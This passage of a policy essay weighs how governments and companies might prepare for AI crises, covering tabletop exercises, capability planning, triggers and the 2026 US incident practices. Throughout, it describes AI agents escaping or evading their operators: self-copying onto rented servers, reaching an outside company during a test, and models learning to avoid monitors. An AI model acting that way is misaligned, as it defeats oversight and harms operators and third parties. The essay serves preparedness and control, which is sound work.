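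Montgomery and Nelson see good reasons for doing this. People tend to treat small probabilities as zero. Before September 2001, American agencies failed to act on warnings that aircraft could be used as weapons because they thought the plot highly unlikely. An invented crisis can also reveal real weaknesses. Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, showed that hospitals lacked spare capacity and that state and federal authorities would clash over policy.

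But frightening scenarios distort judgement too. People who are afraid tend to neglect probability altogether, so one vivid disaster can distract them from several likelier ones. Adding details makes this worse, because a detailed story is more convincing even though each added event makes it less likely. Montgomery and Nelson worried about AI doomsday scenarios in particular, and many more have appeared since. In September, Bremmer (2026) analysed a new wave of doomsday rhetoric in *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t*.

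Their most serious charge is that planning for one disaster can make another more likely. They cite Nancy Kanwisher, who found that 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was highly unlikely. Planning for surprise attacks encouraged governments to keep weapons on hair-trigger alert, which raised the risk of an accidental launch. Similarly, if AI planners always imagine a model that copies itself within seconds, they will favour automatic cut-offs, and a false alarm could then disconnect a hospital.

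Montgomery and Nelson's critique does less damage to planning for loss of control than it might seem to. They object to an exotic story in which an AI exterminates humanity while making paperclips, but the "more likely dangers" they say it crowds out include an AI that deliberately seizes power. They recommend a diverse set of scenarios, including ordinary ones, written with expert help. They also want scenarios to stay close to existing capabilities. That advice has held up less well, because in 2020 it would probably have excluded AI agents that break the limits of a test and reach an outside company, as several did in 2026. It still seems right for institutions, which change slowly. A plan that relies on perfect co-operation between five agencies is unrealistic.

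Chorev and Predd's advice is sound if the hardest case is one scenario among several. The hardest case is useful for finding powers that a response would need but nobody has. Milder cases are better for testing whether officials would use the plan, because such cases will be more common.

### Six conditions

The historical cases suggest six conditions that make a plan more likely to be of use to leaders. None of them holds without exception.

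| Condition | Cases that support it | Cases that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted carrier near the decision | Bank holiday, 1933; monetary union, 1990; the Iraq papers, whose organiser the Pentagon kept out | Bay of Pigs, where trusted officials carried a bad plan |
| Legal powers already found | Bank holiday; Britain's draft bill on pandemic powers | Bank rescue, 2008, for which Congress passed a new law |
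| Options that can be separated | Bank rescue; monetary union | Bay of Pigs, where the landing depended on air strikes that Kennedy cancelled |
| Recent revision | Rainbow 5; Britain's influenza strategy, more than eight years old when Covid-19 came | German war plans, which lost their eastern option in a revision |
| Rehearsal | Bank rescue, where the Treasury had never tried an auction and never held one | Bank holiday, which worked unrehearsed; Exercise Cygnus, whose lessons mostly went undone |
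| Fit with leaders' aims | Rainbow 5; monetary union | Bank rescue, where Paulson bought shares despite disliking government ownership |

The evidence is strongest for a trusted carrier, since every plan that leaders adopted had one. In 1933 it helped that members of the outgoing and incoming administrations worked side by side, as the introduction to Awalt's recollections emphasises. But a trusted carrier makes leaders more likely to adopt bad plans as well as good ones.

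Finding a legal power isn't enough if the leader doubts it. Roosevelt's proclamation, as printed in the Statutes at Large (1933), cites the Trading with the Enemy Act. Hoover had the same law available, but Senator Carter Glass shared the attorney general's doubts about it, according to the Cato Institute. In 2008 the power did not exist, and Congress took about two weeks to grant it, after one failed vote. Finding powers early therefore mainly saves time and reduces alarm.

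Separate options let a leader reject one part of a plan without losing the rest. This partly addresses the worry about lock-in and is consistent with Frelinger and Mueller's advice to maximise leaders' long-term options on the way to advanced AI. But drafters have to say which parts really are separate.

The evidence for recent revision and for rehearsal is weaker. The American pandemic playbook fitted Covid-19 better than the health department's newer influenza plan. Revision helps when somebody compares the plan with new facts, but not when officials merely reissue it. Rehearsal exposes faults, but it helps only if somebody then pays to fix them.

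A plan that matches exactly what a leader already wants is very likely to be used, but it does poorly on the counterfactual test because it is very unlikely to change anything. The plans that change the most probably serve an aim the leader already has, by means the leader wouldn't have thought of or couldn't have prepared in time. Sarrazin's paper comes close, since Kohl wanted to keep East Germans at home and the paper gave him a detailed way to try.

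These six conditions rest on about a dozen cases, most of them famous, and with that many conditions an analyst can easily explain almost any outcome afterwards. Drafters can use them as questions to ask about a plan, but shouldn't add them up into a score.

### What a plan is worth

A plan's expected value can be written as

V = p·a·d·[(1−w)G − wH] − c − k

where

- p is the chance that the trigger occurs
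- a is the chance that leaders then use the plan
- d is the chance that using it alters their decision
- w is the chance that it alters the decision for the worse
- G is the gain from a better decision, and H the harm from a worse one
- c is the cost of drafting
- k is the expected cost of a leak, meaning the chance of one multiplied by the damage it would do

Multiplying p, a and d gives the chance that the plan changes a decision. The term in brackets is the average result when it does. The drafters' government bears c and the risk k whether or not the crisis comes.

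Take an unendorsed plan with p = 0.1, a = 0.3, d = 0.5 and w = 0.2. Let G and H both be 1,000, c be 1 and k be 2, in whatever unit is convenient (all these figures are invented):

V = 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × (0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 1,000) − 1 − 2 = 0.015 × 600 − 3 = 6

With stakes of 1,000, the plan is barely worth having, and it has a 98.5 per cent chance of changing nothing. Its value is also sensitive to its quality. At w = 0.4, the bracket shrinks to 200, the expected benefit is 3, and V is zero. The plan therefore stops being worthwhile even though it would still improve more decisions than it spoiled.

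Now suppose that the leader endorses it. The chance of use doubles to 0.6, but a leak becomes five times as costly, because the plan now has the leader's name on it:

V = 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 600 − 1 − 10 = 7

Endorsement barely helps in this example, and small changes in the assumptions reverse the order.

| Change to the example | V without endorsement | V with endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 |
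| Trigger half as likely (p = 0.05) | 1.5 | −2 |
| Trigger twice as likely (p = 0.2) | 15 | 25 |
| Worse plan (w = 0.3) | 3 | 1 |
| Better plan (w = 0.1) | 9 | 13 |

With these figures, an unendorsed plan is worth drafting once the trigger's probability exceeds about 3.3 per cent, whereas an endorsed plan needs about 6.1 per cent. Between those two thresholds, officials could sensibly draft a plan and a leader could sensibly refuse to endorse it. The gap exists because endorsement doubles the chance that the plan is used but raises the total cost from 3 to 11. If leaks did little damage, the gap would disappear and endorsement would be better at any probability.

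The same arithmetic can help drafters choose between secrecy and outside advice. If consulting specialists lowers w from 0.2 to 0.1, the expected benefit rises from 9 to 12. But involving more people may also raise k. If k rises from 2 to 4, V still increases from 6 to 7 and the consultation is worthwhile, but if k rises to 6, V falls to 5. The drafters of Plan Z faced this trade-off and chose secrecy.

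Following a plan too faithfully also raises w. *Crisis managers would benefit from a more flexible approach* (Svensson, 2024) reports on research by Edward Deverell and Adrian Ganic into how crisis managers judge performance. The eleven indicators from the research all emphasised rationalisation, control, and following routines and plans. Deverell thinks managers would do better with measures that allow for unclear and unexpected events. Officials who expect their superiors to judge them on how closely they follow a plan will be slow to abandon it when it doesn't fit.

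The formula leaves out several things. It treats p as fixed, although news of a plan can make a bank run more likely. Planning also has effects even if nobody uses the plan, such as getting agencies used to working together or giving a minister false reassurance. Changing a can also change d. If drafters make a plan more agreeable to the leader, and this doubles a from 0.3 to 0.6 but halves d from 0.5 to 0.25, the two changes cancel out.

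V also doesn't measure who bears the burden of a plan, so a plan with a positive V can still be bad for the leader asked to endorse it. The formula doesn't account for an elected leader's right to say no, either. A positive V is a reason to ask again, but it doesn't give officials any authority they lack.

Nobody has good estimates of these quantities. The record of past plans is too biased to estimate a from, and d depends on a decision that never happened. Montgomery and Nelson quote the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once gave a 90 per cent chance of human-level AI arriving between 2005 and 2025 and later called the statement "complete gibberish". The formula is more useful for finding which assumption a choice depends on than for producing a number to give a minister.

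In the gravest crises, drafting costs and embarrassing leaks hardly matter, and this result is fairly robust. If G and H in the example are each 100,000 instead of 1,000, the unendorsed plan breaks even at a w of 0.499, and endorsing it only lowers that figure to 0.498. The choice then depends on whether the plan is more likely to improve the decision than to spoil it, and an enormous G does not favor planning if H is just as large. Officials who plan for a severe loss of control should therefore worry more about errors in the plan than about being found out, and should let critics see the draft even at some risk of a leak.

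## How to plan for AI crises that cannot be predicted

Simulating a crisis with experienced officials and recording what they ask for is an inexpensive way to find the errors in a plan, or to find that there is no plan. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of these simulations, according to *"Day After" AGI Games*. Girven, who works on them, says the goal is preparedness rather than prediction.

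### What simulated leaders lacked

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the scenario over two months, starting in spring 2025. Participants play members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Each session takes two hours and has two turns.

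In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power companies. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

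The participants' choices in the first turn depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they thought an AI system had escaped, they wanted China's help at once in locking down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess in the first hours would be hard to reverse. In every run, participants asked for faster ways to trace such attacks.

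They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. But they didn't know which machines were most at risk, or whether the government could shut them down. They used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors instead, but it covers whole industries and is too broad to identify which machines to disconnect first. Foreign companies had made many of the machines, so American officials would also have needed those companies' co-operation.

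The situation was worse in the second turn, and participants wanted to attack the agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In one run, they realised that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications needed for any co-ordinated response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous. All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing, which somebody would have had to set up beforehand. Smith and colleagues note in their summary that many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

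These results are weaker evidence about leaders than they seem, because only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and only seven of those had been principals. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group of twelve contained a single official, and only the last group consisted entirely of officials. The researchers also made small changes to the scenario between runs, and recorded needs they inferred from the discussion as well as those participants stated.

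The larger problem is that the exercise was designed to find out which capabilities and playbooks participants wished they had, so it was almost certain to produce a list of missing ones. Because no group had a playbook, the exercise can't show whether one would have improved decisions. RAND plans to give future groups draft playbooks to criticise, and perhaps the ability to trace the attack quickly. Comparing those groups with the first four would be a much better test.

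The capabilities participants ask for also depend on the scenario they are given. In Viral Uplift, another scenario in the same RAND series, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report that across ten runs with 119 participants, participants most wanted biological surveillance and early warning. This would help little against AI agents in a power grid, so a government that prepared using either exercise alone would be badly prepared for the other crisis.

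### Why likelihood is a poor guide

Governments usually decide which crises to prepare for by multiplying how likely each one is by how much harm it would do. For AI crises, the likelihood is close to guesswork. Suppose two experts agree that a crisis would cost £200 billion, but one puts its chance at 1 in 50 a year and the other at 1 in 50,000 (all figures are invented). The expected cost is £4 billion a year on the first estimate and £4 million on the second. The first estimate would put the crisis near the top of a national list of priorities, and the second would put it near the bottom.

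Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, the analysis behind the country's public risk register, excludes emerging risks more than two years away and risks with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The likelihood threshold may do little harm, since some forecasts put severe AI risks well above it. The two-year limit is more harmful because, although drafting a plan might take months, recruiting specialists, passing a law and building secure communications can easily take longer than two years. If officials start only when a risk comes within that limit, they may have a plan ready in time but not these more important preparations.

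The register also treats AI as a chronic risk, one that does harm gradually, rather than as a possible cause of a sudden emergency. Even ranking a risk correctly does not guarantee a good plan. Influenza topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, but when a pandemic came, the preparations suited neither the virus nor the policy ministers chose.

A government still has to divide its money among risks, and refusing to estimate their likelihoods doesn't make them equally deserving. Mengesha and colleagues concede that treating every scenario alike is itself a choice, because the mix of scenarios then implicitly determines how much weight each kind of risk gets. Twelve of the fifteen planning scenarios that the US government used in the mid-2000s involved terrorism, so the list of capabilities it derived from them leaned heavily towards terrorism. Likelihood seems reasonable to consider when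 comparing the cost of two preparations, but it is a poor reason to leave a scenario out of the comparison.

### From scenarios to capabilities

In capability-based planning, planners consider a wide range of crises without trying to predict which will come. They work out what a government would need to be able to do in each, then look for abilities that are useful in many of them. Defence ministries have planned this way for decades, and Dutch flood planners use a related approach. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues proposed a version for AI.

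They begin with the four threat classes already described. For each class they chose three yes-or-no questions, which they call axes.

| Threat class | Three questions that define its scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few hold the AI capability? Is the harm tangible? Has AI been improving itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does anyone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised to use AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
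| AI and biology | Does anyone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised? Do only a few hold the capability? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does anyone intend the outcome? Do only a few hold the capability? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three questions with two answers each give eight combinations, and the planners find a scenario for each. This makes them consider cases they might otherwise skip, such as an authorised laboratory that causes an outbreak by accident. If several scenarios fit one combination, they prefer the most severe. Four classes of eight scenarios should give 32 in total, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

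The next step is to list capabilities as pairs of function and target. The team listed 65, including "contain × compute", which means being able to cut an AI system off from computing power. Raters then judge a capability against a scenario by asking five things:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government put it together in time, without specific preparation?
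- Necessary: would the response fail without it, because nothing else could take its place?
- Effectiveness, from 1 to 3: would it make no noticeable difference, some difference, or change the course of the crisis?
- Externalities, from 1 to 3: would using it cost only money and effort, or would it harm other people, perhaps for years?

The first three are yes-or-no questions that a capability must pass to stay under consideration. The last two are scales, which the team keeps separate because a measure can be both very effective and very harmful, as cutting off a region's electricity might be. Because the answers depend on timing, raters imagine the government using the capability at the earliest moment when it is needed, well-meaning officials would know this and agree to act, and the action could still reach its target.

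A government can apply different rules to the same ratings. The no-regret rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is applicable, has an effectiveness of at least 2 and has externalities of no more than 2. Suppose, using invented figures, that the ability to suspend a cloud customer's account is applicable in seven of the eight loss-of-control scenarios and reasonably effective in five of those. In one of the five, the same account runs hospital systems, so suspending it would do severe harm. The capability then scores 4 out of 8.

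Mengesha and colleagues describe a no-regret capability as "useful whatever future arrives and never backfiring", but their formula doesn't account for backfiring. The score of 4 out of 8 would be the same whether using the capability in the other four scenarios did nothing or did terrible damage. This matters when officials don't know which scenario they are in, because they can't tell when to leave the capability unused. The players in Robot Insurgency spent the whole first turn in that position. A stricter rule would also count the scenarios in which mistaken use does severe harm and report that number beside the score.

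### What the pilot found

The team tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each one. Mobilising institutions and joint action with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If this held up in a larger study, a government could begin with those two before ministers had agreed how much risk to accept.

When the team counted only scenarios in which a capability would change the course of the crisis, the share for mobilising institutions fell to 4 per cent, while the share for containing already deployed AI systems rose to 32 per cent, the highest of any capability. Mobilising institutions helps a little in nearly every crisis, so a rule that counts every scenario in which a capability helps will nearly always favour it. A government that bought only from the top of the no-regret list could end up able to co-ordinate a response but unable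 to stop a model.

The pilot also compared what each class of crisis required with what a government could improvise. The gap was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, but 38 per cent for biology and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. That pattern is plausible, even if the exact figures are not, because most rich countries already have public health agencies and cyber-response teams but no organisation that regularly shuts down AI systems against their operators' wishes.

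In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters judged that 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so the response would fail if any one of them were missing. If each of the twelve worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the response would work only 0.9¹² = 28 per cent of the time. Making one of them perfect would raise this to just 31 per cent. This is a good argument against spending the whole budget on a single impressive capability. However, it depends on the raters being right about the lack of substitutes, which is hard to judge for a response that no state has attempted.

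All these results are weak evidence. The pilot rated 13 capabilities against 28 scenarios, which covers 364 of 1,820 possible pairs, and the people who designed the method supplied the ratings. The ratings also assume a generic, competent government, so they don't show what Britain or any other state can do. Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the specific ranking as tentative. They also tried using language models as raters, which would save much time, but think someone must first check the models' ratings against experts' ratings. The pilot does show that five people without funding can carry out the method in one summer.

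That makes it attractive to officials whose leaders have not asked for a plan. A table of capabilities can come entirely from published sources and doesn't assert that any particular disaster is likely, so a leak would be less embarrassing than a leak of Plan Z would have been. A leaked table might show an enemy where the state is weak, though Mengesha and colleagues think a capable enemy could work that out anyway. But filling in the table is only drafting, and someone with a budget still has to decide whether to buy the capabilities.

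### A model on rented computers

The scenario in which a model copies itself onto rented cloud servers is useful for trying this out, because it involves at least two companies and possibly two countries.

Detection is difficult because each company has only part of the evidence. The developer could recognise its model, and might notice a very large file leaving its network. The cloud company can see that a customer is using many specialised chips and who is paying for them, but may not know what software is running on them. Unless the two companies talk, neither may realise what has happened. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) point out that detection relies mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks. They want governments to improve information sharing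 and to track computing resources. In this example, the cloud company would need to know which unusual patterns to report and to whom.

Several agencies could reasonably claim to lead the response. Copying the model might be a crime, an intelligence matter or an attack by a foreign state, and on the first day nobody may know which. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found that the US government's AI Action Plan left questions about implementation and authorities unresolved. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution in advance for each class of crisis. This is sensible but insufficient when the cause is unknown, because theft by a foreign state would belong to a different class from a model that escaped by itself. A plan also needs one agency to lead for the first few days whatever the cause, and a named official who can transfer the lead once the cause is known.

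The agency would then need powers and preparations roughly in this order:

| Action | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|
| The developer confirms that the copy is its model | A duty to report, and someone who answers at night |
| The cloud company identifies the customer and keeps its records | A power to demand data quickly |
| The cloud company suspends the account | A power to order a temporary suspension, with a rule on who pays if the alarm is false |
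| Other cloud companies search for more copies | A way to recognise the model without distributing its weights |
| A foreign government does the same on its territory | An agreement with that government |
| Independent experts check the results | Staff with the skill to do it, and access to the machines |

A minister could sign orders for only two of these in an afternoon, and both orders need a law that authorises them. Engineers have to work out how to recognise a copy months earlier. The second and third actions also conflict, because suspending the account immediately could destroy evidence of where else the model has gone, while waiting gives the model time to spread. The people on duty will not have time to settle this question, so the plan should include a default, such as suspending the account after one hour unless the lead agency objects.

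The decision to end the emergency has to depend on how thoroughly responders have searched, since nobody can prove that no copy exists on an offline disk. For example, the emergency might end when every large cloud company has searched twice without finding anything. Individual measures can end much earlier. A customer whose suspended account is cleared should get it back within hours, even if the search continues for weeks. Gruetzemacher (2026) treats resilience, meaning infrastructure and institutions that can withstand an incident, as separate from the response. Resilience is needed because a hidden copy may survive the search, and the remaining protection is then that the systems it might attack are hard to damage.

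### Two sets of recommendations

Two earlier groups also considered what a government should prepare. Wasil and colleagues made ten proposals to the US government in July 2024, and Somani and colleagues published their recommendations a year later. They agree about most of the problems but disagree about where to start.

Wasil and colleagues want the government to have its own sources of information. Officials would regularly interview staff at the leading developers, run a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and place auditors inside companies, as the American nuclear regulator does with its resident inspectors. A new office would draw up plans and alert the president's advisers. Somani and colleagues leave more of the work to developers, who would write their own rules for escalating a problem, rehearse them, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Governments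 would consider making companies report incidents, and would protect whistleblowers.

Each approach covers a weakness in the other. In the main scenario of Wasil and colleagues, a company's safety staff ask for a pause and its leaders refuse because they fear their competitors. Escalation rules written by those leaders would be of little use. But a developer can shut down a model on its own servers in minutes, long before an inspector could reach anyone in government. It therefore makes sense for the company to be responsible for shutting down the model, and for the government to have a way of learning that a shutdown is needed that doesn't depend on the company's leaders.

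Wasil and colleagues also point out that when a warning does arrive, a junior official may not know whom to tell, and a senior one may not understand why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security. They suggest plans with simple flowcharts, phone numbers for AI companies and computing providers, and instructions for the most important first actions. In the first 48 hours of their scenario, the government would halt the model's development, secure its weights, and bring AI and security experts together.

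In the rented-computer case, securing the weights would come too late. Wasil and colleagues accept that nobody can "unrelease" weights once they have spread, so for such cases they focus mostly on prevention. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant resources before anyone notices. Both are probably right, but a response plan could still help, because acting quickly on the first day could leave a government with three copies at two cloud companies to find, rather than thousands of copies.

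Wasil and colleagues speculate that, after the first weeks, the United States would probably nationalise AI development and seek an agreement with China. A contingency plan should keep these much more ambitious measures well apart from those for the first 48 hours. Taking over an industry is harder to reverse than suspending an account, so no official should be able to start it by following a flowchart.

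Some of their detection proposals relied on reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A new leader can revoke the order that a capability depends on, so planners need to check each capability's legal basis as well as the telephone numbers in the plan.

### The dispute over triggers

The best evidence for agreeing on triggers in advance comes from three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played a Cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented model whose developer the government had publicly backed, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had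 few safety constraints and that anyone could download, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

The participants had not agreed when a series of cyberattacks would count as a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding. They also had a reason to delay, because acting against FlowGPT meant admitting a failure and damaging a company in which the state had invested. A trigger set beforehand, when no particular company was in trouble, would have made the delay harder to justify.

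Somani and colleagues likewise found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately leave triggers out of their method and acknowledge that this is a limitation. They worry that people who disagree about where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can delay everyone else. They cite research on climate negotiations, where uncertainty about where a dangerous threshold lies can block collective action.

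Loss of control is especially open to this sort of argument because it still has no agreed definition. Stix and colleagues point out that the phrase now appears in a Californian law, a proposed US federal law, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and companies' own safety policies. A company could report that it had crossed a threshold in its own policy, and a regulator could correctly reply that the event did not count as loss of control under the law.

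The Institute for Security and Technology offers graded warning levels instead of a single threshold. It lists seven indicators, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. At level 1, researchers have seen such behaviour only in experiments or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 requires a consistent pattern of them. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

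The incidents of summer 2026 would be hard to place on this scale. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, the behaviour came from a controlled evaluation, which suggests level 1. But an outside company suffered a real attack, which sounds more like level 4. The scale was published months before these incidents, and its designers presumably expected a test to stay inside the laboratory. A better scale would account for whether the system had affected anyone outside the developer's control, wherever the behaviour began.

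Part of the dispute arises because people want one trigger to start everything from a telephone call to a shutdown. Suppose that acting on a real alarm prevents harm of B, while acting on a false one costs F. If q is the probability that the alarm is real, acting is worthwhile when

qB > (1 − q)F, or q > F / (B + F)

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose B is 1,000 for every action. A conference call costs 1, so officials should make it if the probability is above about 0.1 per cent. Suspending one customer costs 50, which gives a threshold of about 4.8 per cent. Closing a large data centre costs 1,000, so officials should do it only if the probability is above 50 per cent. Two officials who put the probability at 5 and 40 per cent disagree strongly about the danger, but both should make the call and suspend the customer, and neither should close the data centre.

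Separate triggers are still political, because somebody has to choose B and F. A false alarm about a national champion would have hurt the ministers in the European exercises far more than it hurt the country, so they might well have set the threshold too high. But officials can agree on the lower triggers fairly easily if they tie them to observable facts, such as a developer being unable to account for a copy of its weights. For the most drastic measures, a trigger could require leaders to meet and decide within six hours without committing them to a particular decision. A leader who refuses to endorse a shutdown plan might accept that.

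### Agreements drafted in advance

None of these powers applies to a data centre in another country. Chatham House argues that governments should prepare "off-the-shelf" agreements, which they negotiate or draft before a crisis and bring into use when one makes them politically possible. It gives three requirements. First, states must settle the core of the agreement, meaning its scope and function. When drafting it, they should agree on the main obligations, the wording, the means of carrying them out and, in general terms, how to deal with states that don't comply. Second, the agreement should consist of separable parts, so that governments can select those that fit the crisis and amend them later. Third, the people who implement it must be ready to use existing enforcement mechanisms, alone or alongside new ones.

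Chatham House's example is the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In this amendment, adopted in October 2016, governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners. According to Chatham House, a full American-led draft was ready years before governments reached political agreement, and this allowed them to act relatively quickly.

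The draft existed, but it was hardly dormant. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controls on HFCs under the protocol in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico submitted their own amendment later that year. They revised and resubmitted it repeatedly while other countries opposed it in public meetings. By 2015 the European Union, India and a group of island states had put forward competing versions. Countries also had to negotiate the starting dates, which differ between groups of countries in the final text. Chatham House itself mentions the informal discussions that let countries explore positions outside the formal talks. Governments reached agreement through seven years of argument, not because a sudden crisis brought the draft into use.

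Kigali is therefore better evidence for open, repeated negotiation than for holding a draft in reserve. The American draft also had its own government's support and lacked only the acceptance of other governments. Of the three requirements, the example best supports using existing machinery. The Montreal Protocol already had regular meetings, reporting rules, a non-compliance procedure and a fund to help poorer countries. An agreement on escaped AI models would have nothing comparable to build on.

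The first two requirements can also conflict. An agreement with many optional parts is easier to sign, but a government may find in a crisis that another member has not accepted the part it needs. For the model on rented computers, the mandatory core could be quite small. Each state would name an office that is always staffed and has the power under domestic law to suspend an account for 48 hours at another member's request. Sharing evidence, searching for further copies and paying compensation could be separate optional parts. National courts and existing agreements on computer crime could deal with most disputes.

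Chatham House thinks that globally agreed, binding action on autonomous systems is decades away at best. It suggests that international bodies prepare procedures within their existing mandates, which would not require a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which co-ordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI. Allied governments' AI safety institutes could form joint rapid-response teams, since they already test models together. These institutes could agree on how to recognise a copied model, and practise finding one, well before their governments decide how to respond, although they could not order a foreign cloud company to switch it off.

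## Existing plans for an AI crisis and who stands behind them

By December 2026, several governments, companies and institutes had made some preparations for an AI crisis. Most of their documents lack at least one of the things a contingency plan needs: a trigger, someone to act, the power to act and a specific action. The most detailed documents cover what a company should do about its own AI agents. Governments have published much less about what they would do if an agent or model escaped its developer's control.

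### The American incident practices

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that get out of control during training or testing. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence and protects government networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to the National Law Review, this was the first government effort to tell people who build and deploy AI agents how to reduce the risks.

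The central term is "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which President Trump ordered agencies in September to use in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term doesn't imply a more capable system. In a control incident, the AI system itself is the source of the trouble, whereas an ordinary cyber incident involves someone attacking a computer system. The agencies' examples include AI agents that operate physical equipment without authorisation, contact outsiders or make unauthorised payments. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

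An action counts only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies treat its action as instructed. A TechRadar article calls this exclusion a blind spot. The exclusion makes sense for statistics, because an agent that obeys an attacker has a different fault from one that departs from its task on its own. But an engineer who sees an agent sending files to an unknown server can't tell at first which has happened, and should cut the connection either way. The agencies mostly avoid this problem by giving the shutdown rules a wider scope. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or have been tampered with.

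The preparations start from the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in a company's security. Agents should have only the access they need, and their network traffic should pass through a monitored gateway to a short list of approved addresses. Companies should give particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved. They can also plant "canaries", which raise an alarm when an agent reaches somewhere it should not.

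When an incident occurs, the company should automatically shut down the affected agents and pause similar ones. It should preserve the weights and logs, revoke any passwords or keys the agents obtained, and look for hidden ways back in. Investigators should check important facts with people and models from a different family, presumably because a related model might share the fault.

The rules for restarting are the best part of the document because they set out when a halt can end. A company should rebuild its systems from verified copies, test that monitoring and shutdown work, and replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before work resumes, and the company should record the risk they accepted. The agencies add a rule for incidents during training, when a careless correction could make the model worse. For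 example, a developer who penalises a model for misbehaving only when a monitor catches it might teach it to avoid the monitor. Recovery procedures should therefore neither reinforce the misbehaviour nor make it harder to detect.

The practices specify a trigger, an actor and actions, and the developer can take those actions because it controls its own machines. That control doesn't extend to a model that has copied itself onto rented cloud servers. In that case, under the practices, the developer should notify those whose systems the model compromised and meet any legal duty to report to CISA and law enforcement. It may also report voluntarily to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. The practices don't establish which of these bodies would lead the response or order the cloud company to suspend the account.

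A TechRadar article objects that the document is not written for organisations harmed by an agent, since none of the summer's victims was training or testing one at the time. The criticism is only partly fair, because the practices do ask developers to share timelines and transcripts with victims' responders. But a bank or hospital still has to work out for itself how to respond when it is told of an incident.

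The practices may acquire some legal force anyway. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, and expect the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. The lawyers also suggest running investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that the findings keep whatever legal protection is available. The practices encourage companies to share transcripts with victims, and this advice, though ordinary, could make them slower to do so.

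### Whether the agencies are ahead of the president

The White House ordered the agencies' work. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), slides by two NIST officials dated 14 May, quotes the instruction from the AI Action Plan of July 2025. In that plan, the White House called for "prudent planning" so that if AI systems failed, the damage to critical services would be small and the response quick. It also told the government to promote adding AI to existing incident-response doctrine, and gave NIST the leading role in working with industry on standards. NIST presented the October practices as progress on that recommendation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

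But the order was very general. The quoted passage is about systems that fail and disrupt services, and could easily have led only to advice on restoring a broken chatbot. Officials had to decide that it also covered agents that evade their operators. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, which gave them good reason to do so, and they had far more political cover than Heywood did when he took his staff on an away-day. A broad instruction from the top lets officials work on an alarming case without asking for a new instruction.

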